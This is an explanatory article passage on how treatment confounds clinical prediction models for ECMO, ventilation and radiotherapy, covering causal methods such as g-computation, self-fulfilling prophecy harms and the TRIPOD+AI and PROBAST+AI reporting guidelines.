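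Restricting the data to treated patients is especially common for ECMO, which oxygenates the blood outside the body. A systematic review found 58 studies of models that predict outcomes with ECMO, and all 58 used only patients who had received it. The stated main aim of 11 studies was to inform decisions about starting ECMO in new patients. Such a model might correctly predict that 60% of patients similar to a new patient die on ECMO, but the doctor also needs to know whether 50% or 90% would die without it. Doctors had also chosen which patients received ECMO, and the people they turned down may have differed in ways nobody recorded.

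Restricting by later treatment is even worse. If an analyst defines the unventilated group as patients who never needed a ventilator during their stay, this excludes anyone who deteriorated and needed one on the third day. The group's death rate will therefore underestimate the risk of death when doctors decide to wait.

A model that ignores treatment estimates what van Geloven and colleagues call the risk "under current care". A low risk may depend on treatment that patients received later, as with the asthma patients in the Pittsburgh data. QRISK3, which British doctors use when deciding whether to prescribe statins, has a milder form of the problem. Its developers ignored statins that people started during the ten years of follow-up, so a person's predicted risk may be low partly because similar people went on to take the drug.

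### Prediction under intervention, step by step

Van Geloven and colleagues describe what a model builder must do to make a prediction under intervention, and much of the work comes before any modelling.

1. **Define the estimand**, which is the exact quantity to estimate. For ventilation, it might be the risk of death within 28 days for an adult whose oxygen level has just fallen below a stated limit, if doctors intubate within an hour and if they wait at least a day. The definition should cover only patients for whom both options are possible.
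2. **Set time zero at the decision.** Patients enter the study, treatment begins or doesn't, and follow-up starts at the same moment. The predictors come from before that moment, so that they can't be consequences of the treatment.
3. **List the confounders separately from the predictors.** The analyst may need a doctor's description of laboured breathing for adjustment even if the finished model won't ask for it. The best predictors may be a different set.
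4. **State the assumptions.** Chan and Wong name three. *Exchangeability* means that treated and untreated patients with the same measured confounders would have had the same risks under the same treatment. *Positivity* is the requirement earlier called overlap. *Consistency* means that a patient's observed outcome is the one the estimand describes, which is doubtful if "ventilation" covers both a mask and a tube.
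5. **Estimate the risk under each option**, for instance with *g-computation* or a *marginal structural model*.

In g-computation, the analyst predicts every patient's risk twice, once with the treatment and once without, and averages the results. If the invented hospital recorded severity perfectly, the calculation would be:

> everyone ventilated: (4,000 × 40% + 10,000 × 4%) ÷ 14,000 = 14.3%
>
> nobody ventilated: (4,000 × 50% + 10,000 × 5%) ÷ 14,000 = 17.9%

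For a model meant to use age but not severity, the analyst would average over patients of the same age instead of over all the hospital's patients.

A marginal structural model gives the same answer by weighting. Each patient counts as 1 divided by the probability of the treatment they received. Only 10% of mildly ill patients got a ventilator, so each of those patients counts as ten, while a severely ill ventilated patient counts as one and a third. After weighting, the 4,000 ventilated patients represent all 14,000, and their weighted deaths total 2,000, or 14.3%. The analyst then fits a model of the outcome to the weighted patients.

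These methods are most useful when decisions repeat. A patient's oxygen level at noon affects whether doctors intubate at one o'clock, and intubation affects the oxygen level at two. That later level is both a result of one decision and a reason for the next. In an ordinary regression, the analyst can cause bias either by including it or by leaving it out. With weighting, the analyst multiplies the probabilities of the successive decisions. In g-computation, the analyst predicts the patient's course one hour at a time.

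### Borrowing the treatment effect

Model builders can take the treatment effect from trials instead of estimating it from confounded records. Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, using the records of 4 million people in the UK. For a hypothetical 65-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and a systolic blood pressure of 140, an ordinary model predicted a ten-year cardiovascular risk of 17.68% on blood pressure medication and 15.32% off it. When the team fixed the medication's effect at a value from earlier research, the estimates became 12.79% on medication and 17.25% off it.

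But the corrected model gives the wrong risk at her next visit. Suppose she takes the medication and her blood pressure falls to 120. The model now predicts a risk of 11.05% on medication and 14.96% off it, although nothing else about her has changed. It has counted the benefit twice, once through the medication entry and once through the lower blood pressure. Sperrin and colleagues solve this by always entering her blood pressure from before treatment. Doing the same in intensive care would require each patient's oxygen saturation from before they were given oxygen, which hospitals often won't have.

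Ventilation poses a greater obstacle because, without a trial comparing it with no ventilation, model builders have no trustworthy estimate of its effect and must go back to the clinical records.

### Why unmeasured severity remains an obstacle

With the faulty severity record, g-computation and weighting both estimate that 26.0% of the invented hospital's patients would die if doctors ventilated everyone and 10.9% if they ventilated nobody. The true figures are 14.3% and 17.9%. Both methods assume exchangeability, and neither can recover the severity information missing from the record. For the patient in the earlier table, they would give 37.2% and 18.8%, the same misleading numbers as a model that includes ventilation. Calling these numbers predictions under intervention would make them more dangerous, because doctors would have permission to act on them.

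Testing the model may not reveal the problem. An analyst can observe a patient's outcome with treatment or without it, but not both, so cannot check both predictions for the same patient. Sperrin and colleagues mainly tested their models on outcomes adjusted using the same treatment effects as in the models. They acknowledge that this tests the rest of the model but assumes the treatment effects are correct.

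They also tried a test that does not rely on treatment effects estimated elsewhere. It follows people only while they keep to one treatment strategy, then reweights them to represent everyone. One of their models appeared miscalibrated in this test, but the test was weak because a small number of people carried much of the weight. When the team used the same approach to estimate the treatment effects from the records, the effects came out reversed, and Sperrin and colleagues suspect residual confounding. If 4 million records were not enough to find the right direction of effect for drugs that trials have studied for decades, a few thousand intensive care stays are unlikely to establish the effect of a ventilator.

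Trial data would remove the confounding, and van Geloven and colleagues note that purely predictive methods can then be enough. But trials are often too small and too selective to support individual predictions, and some of the difficulty returns when patients stop their assigned treatment.

### Editing a readable risk curve

Builders can correct a glass-box model more directly. It adds up one curve per variable, so they can redraw a curve that looks wrong, for example to remove asthma's apparent protective effect. Editing a curve after training leaves the other curves unchanged, so they don't absorb the variable's effect as they can when it is left out of training. Alternatively, builders can set a constraint before training, such as a rule that risk must never fall as creatinine rises.

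The objection to forcing the risk curve never to fall is that it replaces the data with a belief and may not fix the problem. In the earlier creatinine example, the observed risks at 4, 5, 6 and 7 mg/dL were 20%, 21%, 18% and 15%, because doctors treated more patients at the higher levels. If each level has the same number of patients, the best-fitting curve that never falls is a flat line at 18.5%. At 7 mg/dL, this is too high for patients under current care, whose risk is 15%, and far too low for untreated patients, whose risk is 35%. To raise the curve to 35%, the builder would need to get the untreated risk from another source.

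Clinicians' beliefs can also be wrong. When clinicians judged the 126 rules from MIMIC-II, they underestimated the danger of high urea and bilirubin. Editing the model to agree with them would have hidden that danger.

Sperrin and colleagues measured how much accuracy was lost under a constraint with much better evidence behind it. They fixed the effects of blood pressure, cholesterol and body mass index at values derived from published research. Predicted risk differed from observed risk by 0.5 percentage points on average, and by at least 1.4 points for one person in ten. They then built a two-part model, with an ordinary prediction for the first visit and a separate causal calculation for any later change, which reduced the average gap to 0.1 points.

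The two-part design seems more promising for treatment markers in general. The first part can use existing medication as a sign of unrecorded illness, while the second handles decisions, so nobody needs to change the medication entry to estimate a drug's effect. The design still depends on knowing the causal effects. Where these are unknown, a hospital might do better to leave the curve unedited and forbid its use for withholding treatment. Editing the curve can be a reasonable precaution if it makes staff more careful with a group of patients, but the builder should publish the original beside the edited version.

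### How an accurate model can cause harm

If a hospital ignores these warnings and bases treatment on an ordinary prediction, it can harm patients without the model's accuracy falling, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) prove in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. A hospital that relies on a drop in accuracy to reveal harm might therefore miss it.

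Their example is radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. A hospital that has treated everyone decides to treat only the patients whom a model expects to live longest, to spare the others the side effects. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse prognosis, so they no longer get radiotherapy, even though their tumours respond to it better.

In an invented example, 600 of 1,000 patients with slow-growing tumours survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of 1,000 patients with fast-growing tumours, 400 survive with radiotherapy and 200 without it. Under the new policy, 200 more patients die within six months, yet the model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the patients with a poor prognosis now do even worse.

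The proof covers a simple case in which doctors treat everybody or nobody before they have the model. Afterwards they treat only patients whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold. The prediction depends on one yes-or-no characteristic, which divides patients into two groups, and the mix of patients stays the same. If the outcome is good, such as survival, and treatment hurts neither group, the AUROC cannot fall. The policy is still harmful if it takes an effective treatment away from one group. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also ran simulations in which some treatments helped one group and hurt the other, and found that the policy could cause harm while the AUROC rose, even without extreme treatment effects. They leave more realistic cases to future work, including hospitals that already treat according to severity, as nearly all do with ventilators.

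In the same setting, a *falling* AUROC can result from effective treatment. If a hospital that treated nobody starts giving an effective drug to high-risk patients, their risk moves closer to everyone else's and the model separates the groups less well. Managers who watch only the AUROC might withdraw a policy that is saving lives.

Calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed risks, is more informative but easy to misread. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model in this setting is well calibrated both before and after its introduction, it has not changed treatment in any way that affected outcomes. In the radiotherapy example, calibration would worsen because the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% now survive. If the hospital responded by updating the model, the new version would predict 20%, look accurate again and give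 doctors even more reason to withhold treatment.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar hypothetical case in which a hospital refuses ECMO to patients whose predicted survival is below 10%, including people who have had stem-cell transplants. If ECMO later improves enough to help these patients, the hospital will never find out, because none of them receives it.

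Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a *cluster randomized trial*, in which researchers randomly choose which caregivers have access to the model, then compare how the two groups' patients fare. Comparing outcomes before and after the model's introduction gives weaker evidence, because other things at the hospital may change at the same time.

### What the reporting guidelines ask

TRIPOD+AI is the main checklist for papers about prediction models. Under the *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), papers should describe any treatments that patients received and how the researchers handled them, "if relevant". The *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist* (2024) divides these into treatments given before or at the start of follow-up and treatments given after the prediction that could change the outcome. Under the expanded checklist, papers should also state which clinical decision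 the model is meant to support and at what point in a patient's care.

A paper can meet these requirements and still mislead, because TRIPOD+AI covers reporting and does not prescribe methods. Researchers may also report too little. The original TRIPOD checklist already included treatment, yet *Treatment use in prognostic model research*, a review of cardiovascular studies, found that many gave too little detail about treatment for readers to judge how it affected the results.

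*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for judging the quality of such studies. It has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it, covering participants and data sources, predictors, outcomes and analysis. Users also rate whether the model suits their intended purpose. A reviewer could use that rating to object to a model that claims to guide the decision to start ECMO but covers only patients who received it. Van Geloven and colleagues want both guidelines to include a description of the estimand, so that authors have to state the treatment conditions under which their predictions hold.

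### Wording for a treatment marker

Authors can prevent much of the confusion in the sentences around a SHAP chart or a table of odds ratios. "Risk factor", "driver" and "modifiable" all suggest that changing the treatment would change the outcome. "Independent predictor" is just as easy to misread. For a model that predicts risk under current care, a paper could write:

> Ventilator status contributed most to the model's predictions. Doctors ventilated the patients who seemed most ill, and our data record severity incompletely, so we cannot tell from this result whether ventilation raised or lowered anyone's risk. The predictions apply to patients who receive the care that was usual at this hospital during the study. Users should not change the ventilator entry to estimate the effect of starting or stopping ventilation.

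If the authors have estimated risks under intervention, they should put the main assumption next to the numbers:

> We estimate this patient's 28-day risk of death as A% if doctors intubate now and B% if they wait at least 24 hours. These estimates assume that we measured every reason for intubation that also affects survival. We could not verify this assumption with our data.
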